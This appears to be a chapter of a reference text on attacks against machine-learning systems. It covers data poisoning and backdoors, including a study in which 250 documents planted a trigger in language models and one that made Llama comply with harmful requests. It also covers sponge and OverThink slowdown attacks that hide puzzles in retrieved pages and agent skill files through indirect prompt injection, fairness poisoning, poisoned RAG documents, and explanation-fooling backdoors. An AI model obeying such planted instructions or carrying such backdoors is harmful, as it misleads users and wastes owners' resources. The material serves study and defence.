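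Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's answers to particular inputs without affecting its other answers. Zhao's team describes one method, called feature collision. The attacker alters training examples of the class he wants, but not their labels, until the model's internal representation of them is almost the same as that of his target. The model then tends to give the target their label too. A fraudster could alter records of good borrowers this way and later submit his own application unaltered. The lender's test would still show 100 errors unless it included his application.

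The fraudster might instead plant a backdoor by adding records in which every applicant with the job title "lamplighter" repaid the loan. The model would then approve any application with that job title, including applications nobody had thought of at the time of the attack. It would again make 100 errors on a test without lamplighters.

Zhao's team say such attacks are easy to hide partly because deep networks are large enough to memorise a few odd examples with little effect on how they handle ordinary ones. They class both targeted and backdoor poisoning as attacks on integrity.

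### 250 poisoned documents

Anyone can publish text that may end up in a language model's training data, but the amount of other text long seemed to offer some protection. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. A 13-billion-parameter model might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

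Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and trained every combination three times, producing 72 models.

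Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as visible degradation.

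The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four sizes of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave the larger models no visible protection.

Two further experiments suggest that the same holds for attacks that do more than produce gibberish. In one, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German at the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The models also continued in English after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. In the other experiment,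 the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

The difference matters to an attacker because one person can write 250 web pages but not 155,000. However, the pages must survive the developer's filtering and end up in the training set. The team measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, but companies normally train a model further before they release it. In the Pythia experiment, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. The results also cover only models with up to 13 billion parameters and may not hold for the largest ones. Kimi K3, a current open model, has 2.8 trillion, more than 200 times as many.

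### Is gibberish an integrity or an availability attack?

Souly and colleagues call their gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, a term from computer security for attacks on availability. Zhao and colleagues classify every backdoor as an attack on integrity, which would include this one. Vassilev and colleagues also list backdoor poisoning under integrity rather than availability, although they include data poisoning in general under availability.

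An availability breakdown has to affect users other than the attacker, so whether a trigger causes one depends on who sends it. Suppose the trigger is a random string that only the attacker knows. If he types it into the lender's assistant, he gets gibberish, which shows that he controls the model's output. But everyone else still gets good answers, so he hasn't denied service to any other user.

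Now suppose the trigger is the name of a large local employer, which appears on all its employees' payslips. Any employee who uploads a payslip gets gibberish. The assistant is unusable for these applicants, even though it still replies promptly. The attacker could achieve the same effect with an arbitrary trigger if he could plant it in documents that other applicants upload.

So the backdoor is an availability attack if the trigger reaches other people's inputs. It can also be an integrity violation, since the attacker chose the output. But most integrity attacks work because someone relies on the wrong output. A lender won't approve a loan based on random tokens, and the applicant can see that something is broken.

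The increase in perplexity measures the attacker's control over the model when the trigger is present. To measure the loss of service, a tester would also need to know how often the trigger appears. If it appears in one request in 10,000 and always works, the lender loses 0.01% of its service and its staff might never notice, but the employer's staff lose the service entirely.

The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows up only after a model has learned to refuse. The method also works for other goals, such as misuse in the Llama experiment.

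### Sponge examples

An attacker can also slow a model down without tampering with its training, by sending it inputs that take unusually long to process. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) named such inputs for the energy they soak up, and described theirs as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. The attacker maximises energy use or processing time while keeping the input size fixed, because anyone can slow a system down by sending it more text. The model's answer does not have to stay correct.

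A sponge attack exploits the gap in computation between average and worst-case inputs of the same size. A language model reads a common word as one token and a rare one as several. Shumailov's team give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-character word that becomes four tokens. With one typing error it becomes seven, and if every second character is a slash, 16 characters can become 16 tokens. Computation grows with the number of input and output tokens, so the most effective sponges make the model write a very long reply.

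To find them without access to the model's parameters, the team used a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate a pool of random inputs, send them to the model and time each reply.
2. Keep the slowest 10%.
3. Join the beginning of one to the end of another, change a few words at random, and repeat with the new pool.

Sponges found with access to the model's internals raised energy use and response time by a factor of about 20 to 30 on several translation models, but slowed image classifiers much less. The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing its internals. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The team suspected that the service stored earlier results for reuse, so an unusually fast baseline may partly explain the size of the factor, although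 6 seconds is a long wait for 50 characters in any case.

The search can take many queries, about 200,000 in the Azure work. A later survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), points out that a black-box search also slows down as it succeeds, because each improvement makes the target take longer to answer the next query. An attacker who can interfere with training, such as a contractor who trains the model for its owner, does not need this search. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) changed a few of a model's updates during training so that it used more energy and time on every input, including those from ordinary users.

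### Slowdown attacks on reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users often don't see these reasoning tokens, but the tokens still cost money, and their number varies from case to case. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) increases this number by planting a puzzle in a document that the model reads. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read while processing someone else's request.

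In the paper's notation, q is the user's question, z is the material that the model retrieves to answer it, and R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens. The attacker looks for altered material z\* that maximises the expected R(q, z\*) while keeping the answer about the same. This condition, which sponge examples lack, matters because a user who gets a good answer has no reason to complain.

The attacker first needs a puzzle that makes the model reason at length. A puzzle's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of this. Across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 reasoning tokens on average, while a Sudoku took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues think long puzzles made of many small steps work best because the model can check each step, find a mistake and go back. They mostly used Markov decision processes, which are planning problems where each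 move leads to a new state and a reward. To improve a puzzle, they showed a language model a few of the best examples so far, asked it for new ones, and measured how many tokens each new one took.

The attacker must also get the model to solve the puzzle without mentioning it to the user. In one example, the user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars, and the model consults an encyclopedia article. The attacker has inserted a decision problem into the article, with an instruction to work the word "true" or "false" into the answer depending on the solution. The attack increased the model's reasoning tokens almost 28-fold, from 384 to 10,624, and the model still replied correctly that nobody has landed on Mars.

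Kumar's team tested a general version of the attack, written without knowledge of the question, on nine models and five kinds of task. FreshQA has questions about facts in the news and in encyclopedias, SQuAD has questions about a given passage, and the other tasks involve longer chains of reasoning, such as solving a murder mystery.

| Model and task | Usual reasoning tokens | Under attack | Ratio | Accuracy, usual and under attack |
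|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100%, 100% |
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 91%, 95% |
| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20 | 100%, 99% |
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 | 2.7 | 80%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1, team allocation | 440 | 600 | 1.4 | 56%, 54% |

The usual measure of such an attack is the number of tokens or seconds under attack divided by the number without it. This ratio can mislead when the baseline is small. By this measure, the attack on o1 looks more than three times as strong on SQuAD as on FreshQA, but it added about 7,300 tokens on SQuAD and 6,600 on FreshQA. The ratios differ so much because SQuAD questions are easier, so o1 normally uses few tokens on them. An owner who wants to predict the bill needs the number of added tokens. At the price of $10 per million tokens that Kumar's team give for GPT-5, the attack raises the reasoning cost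 of a SQuAD question from 0.15 cents to 2.9 cents, which adds about $28,000 over a million questions.

Newer models did not resist better. On the same general attack, Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar's team also attacked coding agents by hiding puzzles in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 2.8 for Claude Code, 4.3 for Codex and 12.7 for OpenCode, and the finished programs passed all their tests. The paper's abstract gives a maximum factor of 17 for coding agents, but the highest average in its results is 12.7. Counting only reasoning tokens can understate the attack's effect. Claude Code's ordinary output more than quadrupled, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545, because agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzle.

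If the lender's assistant tried to solve such a puzzle in a template letter, applicants might wait longer or the lender might pay more. Only a long wait would be an availability breakdown. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks only for predictive systems, so in their index this attack would fall under indirect prompt injection against a generative system's availability.

The lender could limit the number of tokens or seconds per request. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a limit of this kind in 2020, based on the worst performance expected from honest inputs. It would cap the bill, but a model that reaches its limit halfway through a puzzle may return an incomplete answer or none, in which case the attacker would have denied service instead of wasting money. Kumar and colleagues tested three filters for malicious prompts, and none flagged the puzzles, which contain nothing harmful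 or forbidden.

### Wrong answers from language models

Testers of image classifiers can keep the right answer the same by limiting changes to a small ε. Text has no equally convenient limit. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while adding a whole paragraph on another subject may not change it. A language model's robust accuracy therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester permits, and the figures are harder to compare than those for CIFAR-10.

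Irrelevant text can be enough to cause mistakes. Kumar and colleagues cite CatAttack, in which researchers added a fixed, unrelated remark, such as one about how much cats sleep, to problems for reasoning models. The remark did not change the correct answers, but the odds of a wrong answer more than tripled.

Kumar's team tried to keep the answers right, but accuracy still fell slightly overall. They report that the attack maintains accuracy, which is roughly true of any single row in their results. Across the 45 combinations of model and task, however, accuracy fell in 30, rose in 9 and did not change in 6, with an average fall of about 2 percentage points. The largest fall, 14 points for Claude 3.7 on murder mysteries, amounts to about seven questions and could be partly chance, but 30 falls against 9 rises would be unlikely if the puzzles had no effect. An attacker who wanted wrong answers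 would have chosen different text and probably done more damage, so these are not robust accuracies in the sense used for images.

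## Attacks on fairness

An attack on fairness succeeds when it increases group disparity, the difference between demographic groups in a measure such as approval rate or error rate. The attacker usually must also keep overall accuracy close to normal to avoid an investigation.

The lender's model starts with a 10% error rate for both the 800 applicants in group A and the 200 in group B. Suppose someone poisons the training data so that the error rate rises to 30% in group B but stays the same in group A. The model now makes 60 errors in group B and 140 in total. Its accuracy falls only from 90% to 86%, but the gap between the two groups' error rates grows from 0 to 20 percentage points.

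Overall accuracy falls by group B's share of the applicants times the rise in its error rate, or 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If 2% of applicants belonged to group B, the same attack would lower overall accuracy by 0.4 points. A lender that watches only overall accuracy is therefore least likely to notice harm to its smallest groups.

The attacker also has to choose which rate to attack, and the lender which rate to watch.

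### Measures of disparity

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use two common measures. Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares the groups' approval rates, whether or not the approvals were right:

SPD = |P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)|.

Equalized odds difference (EOD) takes the correct decision into account. It compares the approval rates of creditworthy applicants in the two groups, does the same for applicants who are not creditworthy, and keeps the larger difference:

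EOD = max over y of |P(approve | Y = y, group A) − P(approve | Y = y, group B)|,

where Y is the correct decision and y is either "approve" or "refuse". Both measures run from 0 to 1. A model that approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B would score 1 on both.

Here EOD always means equalized odds difference. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, use the same abbreviation for equality of opportunity difference, which is measured only on people who should get the favourable outcome.

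Suppose that half of each group is creditworthy, and that the lender's original errors are evenly split between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals (40 of each in group A, 10 of each in group B). All the measures are then zero. Four different attacks would change them as follows, in percentage points:

| Effect of the attack | Accuracy | Gap in error rates | SPD | Equality of opportunity | EOD |
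|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 more wrongful refusals in group B | 86% | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 more wrongful refusals and 20 more wrongful approvals in group B | 86% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 more wrongful approvals in group B | 86% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Same number of errors, but all of group A's are wrongful approvals and all of group B's wrongful refusals | 90% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A lender that checked only SPD would miss the attack that adds both kinds of error to group B, because the group's approval rate stays at 50%. Equality of opportunity does not account for the extra wrongful approvals, which can leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay. When the attacker changes only which kind of error each group receives, accuracy and the gap in error rates stay the same.

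EOD detects all four attacks, but it relies on the lender's record of who was creditworthy. If an attacker falsified those records to make many creditworthy applicants in group B appear uncreditworthy, a model that refused them would look accurate and, by EOD, fair. SPD doesn't use those records, so it would still show the difference in approvals.

### Gradient-based poisoning

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, described the first poisoning attack on fairness that Mehrabi's team knew of. They start from a ratio instead of a difference:

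D = P(favourable outcome | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable outcome | advantaged group).

Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 suggests unfair treatment. The attacker wants to make D as small as possible. D jumps each time a decision flips, so it has no useful gradient for the attacker to follow, and Solans's team replaces it with a loss. In the lender's case, the attacker would take a separate set of applicants, label everyone in group B "approve" and everyone in group A "refuse", and look for the poisoned training record that maximises the trained model's loss on those labels. A model that is as wrong as possible about these labels refuses group B and approves group A.

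To find such a record, the attacker starts with a real one and flips its label. The attacker then calculates how a small change to each feature would shift the trained parameters, and through them the loss. Each feature is moved in the direction that raises the loss, within the range found in real data, and the process repeats until the loss barely increases. Flipping the label first matters because a record that the model already classifies correctly may have a gradient of almost zero, which is too small to guide the search.

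The team tested the attack on synthetic data (2,000 records at a time) and on COMPAS, a much-studied set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, used to predict which of 6,167 people were rearrested within two years. The attack increased disparity in every setting and affected accuracy less. An attacker without access to the real model or its training data could also succeed by optimising the poison against a substitute model. On COMPAS, this black-box attack became erratic once the share of poison passed about 20%, and it sometimes reduced accuracy enough to make the attack noticeable. Poison designed for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

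On the synthetic data, the attack widened the gap mainly by helping the advantaged group. More people in that group wrongly received the favourable outcome, while wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group fell slightly. A lender that looked only for new harm to the disadvantaged group could miss such an attack.

### Influence and anchoring attacks

Mehrabi's team proposed two further methods. Their influence attack also follows a gradient, but it maximises a sum of two terms:

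loss on accuracy + λ × covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary.

The covariance is large when the model tends to place one group on the approval side of the boundary and the other on the refusal side. Raising λ makes the attack target fairness more and accuracy less.

In the anchoring attack, which doesn't need a gradient, an attacker might pick a bad credit risk from group A and add many near-copies of that person's record, all labeled "approve", then pick a good risk from group B and add near-copies labeled "refuse". The copies pull the decision boundary past the chosen applicants and others who resemble them. The attacker can choose these applicants at random or look for those with the largest number of similar neighbors.

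Mehrabi and colleagues tested both methods on COMPAS, the German Credit dataset, and a survey used to predict whether someone has ever used cocaine. They grouped people by gender in all three. The influence attack affected fairness the most. Anchoring was faster and usually reduced accuracy less.

Both teams also ran an earlier poisoning attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and found that it had much less effect on fairness. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, measured the difference with a single attack that they could adjust to emphasize either accuracy or fairness. They attacked a model trained on COMPAS with its equalized odds gap on the training data limited to 5 points.

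| Attack | Accuracy on test data | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 8.2 points |
| Selects real records to reduce accuracy | 79.6% | 6.1 points |
| Selects real records to reduce fairness | 80.2% | 18.5 points |
| Alters the features of records to reduce fairness | 89.7% | 20.7 points |

The two attacks that select real records reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, but one more than doubled the fairness gap and the other narrowed it. So a tester can't infer an attack's effect on fairness from its effect on accuracy. Altering features was much more efficient, producing the largest gap while reducing accuracy by about 5 points.

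### The Proportional Fairness Attack

Chan and Tong prove that enough poison can make one kind of model as unfair as possible. A naive Bayes classifier treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the results. For the lender, the odds of approval would be

[P(approve) / P(refuse)] × [P(group | approve) / P(group | refuse)] × a similar ratio for each other feature.

The attacker adds members of group A labeled "approve" and members of group B labeled "refuse", with random values for all other features. Keeping the total numbers of approvals and refusals equal makes the first ratio 1. As the poison accumulates, the ratios for income, debt and the other features also approach 1, because random values carry no information about the label. The group ratio grows without limit for group A and shrinks towards zero for group B. Eventually the model approves everyone in group A and refuses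 everyone in group B.

Suppose the lender's training data has the same make-up as its test data, with 100 creditworthy applicants from group B among the 500 labelled "approve" and 100 other group B applicants among the 500 labelled "refuse". The group ratio for B is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so belonging to the group makes no difference. The attacker adds 500 approved members of group A and 500 refused members of group B. Group B now makes up 100 of 1,000 approvals and 600 of 1,000 refusals, so the ratio falls to 0.1 / 0.6 and membership in group B cuts an applicant's odds of approval to a sixth.

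The theorem assumes an unlimited amount of poisoned data and a model that receives group membership as an input. It would not directly cover a lender that withholds group membership from its model, although other features, such as an address, might reveal it.

The practical version, called the Proportional Fairness Attack, replaces random features with real records:

1. Train a substitute model on the clean data and the poison so far.
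2. Find the people it does not yet treat unfairly, meaning members of group A whom it refuses and members of group B whom it approves.
3. Estimate which of the two sets would increase the disparity more, and add copies of its records with the labels flipped.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker generates many poisoned datasets this way and keeps the one with the best balance of disparity and accuracy on separate test data. The method requires no gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

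Chan and Tong compared it with random anchoring on the same three datasets and four types of model, or 12 combinations. They ran two versions of anchoring, one that chose among candidate datasets by accuracy and one that chose by disparity. The attacker could add as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Data and model | Attack | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
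|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| | Anchoring, chosen for disparity | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| | Proportional | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −1.3 | −7.2 | −5.0 |
| | Anchoring, chosen for disparity | −1.7 | −5.7 | −3.6 |
| | Proportional | −30.6 | +77.5 | +77.5 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | +2.5 | −1.3 | −1.8 |
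| | Anchoring, chosen for disparity | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
| | Proportional | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |

The proportional attack produced by far the most disparity overall. It raised EOD by more than 70 points on the decision trees for all three datasets. Anchoring, by contrast, made the COMPAS tree slightly fairer and raised EOD by at most 21 points on the other two. EOD reached its maximum of 1 in four of the 12 combinations.

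The paper describes the effect on accuracy as minimal, but at this budget the attack lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 41.9 points. Some conflict between unfairness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a model that decided purely by gender would be right on only 51% of the COMPAS training records, going by the group sizes and outcomes that Chan and Tong report. None of the attack's 12 results would meet a 4-point limit on the lender's accuracy loss, though an attacker could use less poison or give accuracy more weight. Random anchoring on COMPAS with logistic regression would suit an attacker with that limit much better, since it raised EOD by 33.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

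These results also include a case where two fairness measures disagreed. When the target was a naive Bayes model trained on COMPAS, the version of anchoring chosen for accuracy raised EOD by 13.2 points but lowered SPD by 3.2, so anyone monitoring only SPD would have recorded an improvement.

The attack on COMPAS added 5,771 false records to 5,771 real ones, a scale that is hard to reach. Someone filing sham loan applications would struggle to submit as many as there are real ones in the lender's whole history, but an employee or data supplier might easily add that many false records.

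### Biased answers from poisoned documents

The lender's assistant gives advice instead of making decisions, and an attacker can bias it without changing its training. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds slanted documents to the collection. In its example, a user asks who performs well in math, and the model gives a neutral answer with clean documents but favours one gender when the slanted ones are added.

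The attack has three parts. First, the attacker writes documents that look neutral and credible but lean towards a stereotype, scores them with a reward function, and improves them over several rounds. Second, he makes the system more likely to retrieve them. RAG systems usually turn each question and document into a list of numbers called an embedding and retrieve the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so the attacker shifts his documents' embeddings towards those of the questions he expects. Third, he studies the model's biased answers, writes new documents based on them, and adds those to the collection too.

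The team assume that the attacker can't see the language model's parameters or interfere with its training. But shifting the embeddings appears to require access to the search index. Someone who can only publish a web page would not have that access, and might have to rely on wording that happens to match the questions well.

SPD and EOD need a yes-or-no outcome, so the tester has to define one when the output is a paragraph of advice. For the lender's assistant, it could be whether an answer recommends a smaller loan than the applicant asked for. The tester would send pairs of questions that differ only in the applicant's group and compare how often each group gets that recommendation. The result depends heavily on the choice of outcome, because an assistant could recommend the same loans to both groups and still be ruder to one.

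### A backdoor that affects one group

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that makes a model unfair only when a trigger appears in its input. In *Anchoring Bias* (2026), Luo and Shu planted such a backdoor in multimodal models, which accept images and text. The attacker trains and publishes a model, and the victims download it and update it with their own data.

The model is trained to answer correctly when there is no trigger. When the trigger is present, it should still answer correctly for men but give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for women. In the main experiment, the model diagnosed skin lesions from photographs in the HAM10000 dataset, and the wrong answer was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The trigger combined a pattern spread across the photograph with text added to the question. The pattern could change each colour value by up to 48 on a scale from 0 to 255, six times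 the usual limit in evasion tests on CIFAR-10, so it may be visible. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data.

Later training often weakens a backdoor, so before release Luo and Shu repeatedly updated their own model on further data and adjusted the trigger to work on the updated version. They also trained the model to represent triggered images of women internally as a tight cluster, far from normal images of women, and to leave its representation of images of men almost unchanged. The table shows the results for LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after the victim updated it by a common method that needs little computation.

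| Stage | Men, with trigger | Women, with trigger | Gap with trigger | Gap without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 60.5% | 11.3% | 49.2 points | 8.4 points |
| After one update | 90.7% | 60.6% | 30.0 points | 0.7 points |
| After two updates | 93.2% | 62.3% | 30.9 points | 0.6 points |

Two earlier group-specific backdoors, TrojFair and BadFair, began with larger gaps, but these fell to 9 and 6 points after the same updates. A hospital that updated the new model and then tested it on photographs without the trigger would find almost no difference between women and men. It would have been most likely to notice a difference on release, when the gap without the trigger was 8.4 points. The attack was easier to notice on chest X-rays, where the gap after two updates was 5.2 points without the trigger and 14.4 points with it.

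A group-specific backdoor is useful when the attacker can't choose whose inputs contain the trigger. If the attacker had tampered with a camera so that it stamped the trigger pattern on every photograph, an ordinary backdoor would give everyone the wrong diagnosis, while a group-specific one would give it mainly to women. An ordinary backdoor would be enough if the attacker could add the pattern to women's photographs alone. In the lending example, the trigger might be a code that appears on every application from one branch and leads the model to reject only applicants from group B.

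### Bias as a goal and bias as a means

An attack targets fairness if the attacker would count it as a success only if it changed the disparity between groups. An attack that involves bias but would succeed without that change has a different goal.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, took a commercial classifier that labels images "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work) and used it to sort faces by demographic group. They could only send images and read the scores. They used a genetic algorithm to search for a mask that made the classifier respond differently to two groups. A mask is a fixed set of changes to colour, brightness and shape, applied to every photograph. The attacker then reads "nsfw" as one group and "normal" as the other. On 500 new faces, the best mask separated black from white people with 86% accuracy. Masks for gender and for age over or under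 25 reached 64% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Each search took about five hours and up to 26 million queries.

This attack succeeds if the labels match the people in the photographs. It doesn't change the classifier, so every other user gets the same answers as before, with the same disparity. The attack may use bias, but bias isn't its goal. By the definitions used in this reference, it is closer to misuse, because it makes a system do a task its owner never offered.

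The method requires only that a model respond in consistently different ways to two kinds of input, which may not involve bias in the usual sense. For example, it turned a classifier of handwritten digits into one that distinguishes the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the masks assigned "nsfw" to white faces. Cerreta and Costa suggest that this may point to a bias in the training data and call for further study. Comparing the classifier's outputs on unaltered photographs would test this more directly.

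In other cases the disparity is a side effect. Suppose an attacker alters loan applications on their way to the lender to cause as many errors as possible. The model has seen fewer examples from group B, so its decisions about that group are easier to flip. The attack flips 36 of the 720 correct decisions in group A and 36 of the 180 in group B. The error rates rise to 14.5% and 28%, which opens a gap of 13.5 points, but the attacker would have been just as satisfied if all 72 new errors had been in group A.

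The applicants in group B suffer the same harm whatever the attacker intended, so the lender should measure it regardless. Intent affects how the attacker responds to a fix. If the lender collects more training data from group B and makes decisions about that group harder to flip, an attacker who only wants errors will target whichever applicants' decisions are now easiest to flip, while one who wants disparity will look for another way to harm group B.

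### Who would gain

Mehrabi's team suggest two kinds of attacker: one who wants to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, and one who profits from biased credit decisions. An attacker who wants to discredit a lender needs the disparity to be discovered, but only after the model is in use. The model therefore has to pass the lender's own tests and later fail those of a regulator or journalist. This is easier if they use different measures, such as when the lender checks SPD and the journalist checks EOD.

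Profit is a weaker motive for attacking fairness itself. An applicant who wants a loan can poison the data to get his own application approved, which should take fewer records than changing how the model treats a whole group. An attacker who gains from many decisions at once has more reason to create a disparity. A rival lender, for example, could lend to the creditworthy applicants from group B whom the model refuses, and would want the disparity to stay hidden for as long as possible.

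Other attackers may want only to disadvantage a group. Solans and colleagues imagine the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending who selects training data to harm certain people, and hostile respondents who give false answers to an online survey. The developer is much better placed to do this, and might also hide it with false explanations. All of these attackers are hypothetical in the papers. Solans and colleagues also mention researchers who have used the same technique to make a model fairer, by adding "antidote" records to its training data.

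### Defences

There is much less research on defences than on attacks. Chan and Tong did not test any defences. Mehrabi's team designed their attacks to evade an anomaly detector that discards unusual training records. After each step, the attacks move the poisoned records back into the range that the detector accepts. The team left open whether other defences against accuracy attacks would help against attacks on fairness.

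Van and colleagues tested two methods that enforce fairness: the limit on the equalized odds gap during training, and an adjustment to the model's decisions afterwards to equalise the odds. Neither prevented the attack. With the adjustment, the gap on test data was 9.5 points without an attack and 19 to 20 points under the three attacks aimed only at fairness. Both methods rely on data that includes the poison, so a model can satisfy the fairness rule on that data and still break it for real applicants. Some fairness constraints may even make poisoning easier.

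Luo and Shu tried to defend against their backdoor by removing training examples with unusual internal representations, but the gap on images with the trigger still grew from 7.7 to 16.1 points over successive updates. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, worked better, reducing the gap after two updates from 14.6 to 5.7 points. Luo and Shu argue that 5.7 points would still exceed the level at which fairness auditors usually raise a concern. But the gap occurs on images with the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have.

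Wang, Zhu and colleagues defend RAG systems in two stages. The system first varies each question slightly and combines the search results, so that a document written to match one exact wording has less influence. It then either gives the model fairness instructions based on the retrieved documents or generates several answers and picks the fairest. They report that this reduces the bias effectively. An adaptive attacker could write documents that match many versions of a question.

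The lender's simplest defence is to compare the groups' SPD and EOD on test data that an attacker could not have reached. The size of the test limits how small a gap it can detect. With 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, a gap of up to about 5 points between their error rates could easily be chance. For EOD the margin is about 7 points, because each comparison uses only half of each group. An attacker who kept the gaps below these margins would probably pass a single test. The lender could narrow the margins most efficiently by testing more applicants from group B.

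## Attacks on explanations

An attack on explanations succeeds when it changes what somebody concludes about how a model reaches its decisions. A lender can compare its model's results across groups, but a refused loan applicant sees only his own letter and the reasons in it. If his postcode counted most against him but the letter lists only income and debt, he has no reason to suspect that the model penalises his neighbourhood. He may also spend a year paying off a debt that hardly affected the decision.

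### Attributions, local surrogates and counterfactuals

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its influence on a prediction. For a neural network, the simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients at points between a neutral input, such as a black image, and the actual input. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture.

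A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, explains a decision in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the application and add random noise to their features.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Report the linear model's weights as the features' scores.

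Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the third step as a search for the linear model g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered copies x′, f is the original model, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. SHAP minimises the same kind of sum but takes its weights from game theory. It removes random subsets of features rather than adding noise, and fills the gaps with values from a background dataset. Its scores must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Neither method needs the model's parameters, so a regulator can use either on a model it can only query.

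A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, for example, "You would have been approved if your income had been higher."

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano's *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that people want explanations of the same model for different purposes. A loan applicant wants to understand their own case, a developer wants to know why the model gets certain inputs wrong, and an analyst may be looking for bias against a social group. So an attack has to deceive people only about what they are trying to find out.

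### Three goals

| Goal | What the attacker changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change the explanation but not the prediction | The reasons for a decision | The decision, and nearly all of the input |
| Change the prediction but not the explanation | The decision | The reasons that a reviewer sees |
| Make a discriminatory model look acceptable | An auditor's verdict on the model | The model's decisions about real people |

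The third goal, making a discriminatory model look acceptable, usually involves changing explanations without changing predictions. Randomly shuffling the reasons would achieve the first goal, but for this one the attacker has to replace the incriminating reasons with plausible ones.

The second goal suits a fraudster whose application a loan officer will review. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of the field, calls backdoors of this kind "fully disguising". Suppose the lender's model contains the "lamplighter" backdoor, which approves anyone who gives "lamplighter" as their job title. Without the disguise, an attribution would give the job title a very high score, and the loan officer would notice. With it, the officer would see the same scores as for the application without the trigger. A "red herring" backdoor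 instead changes both the decision and the explanation, so that the new reasons draw attention away from the trigger.

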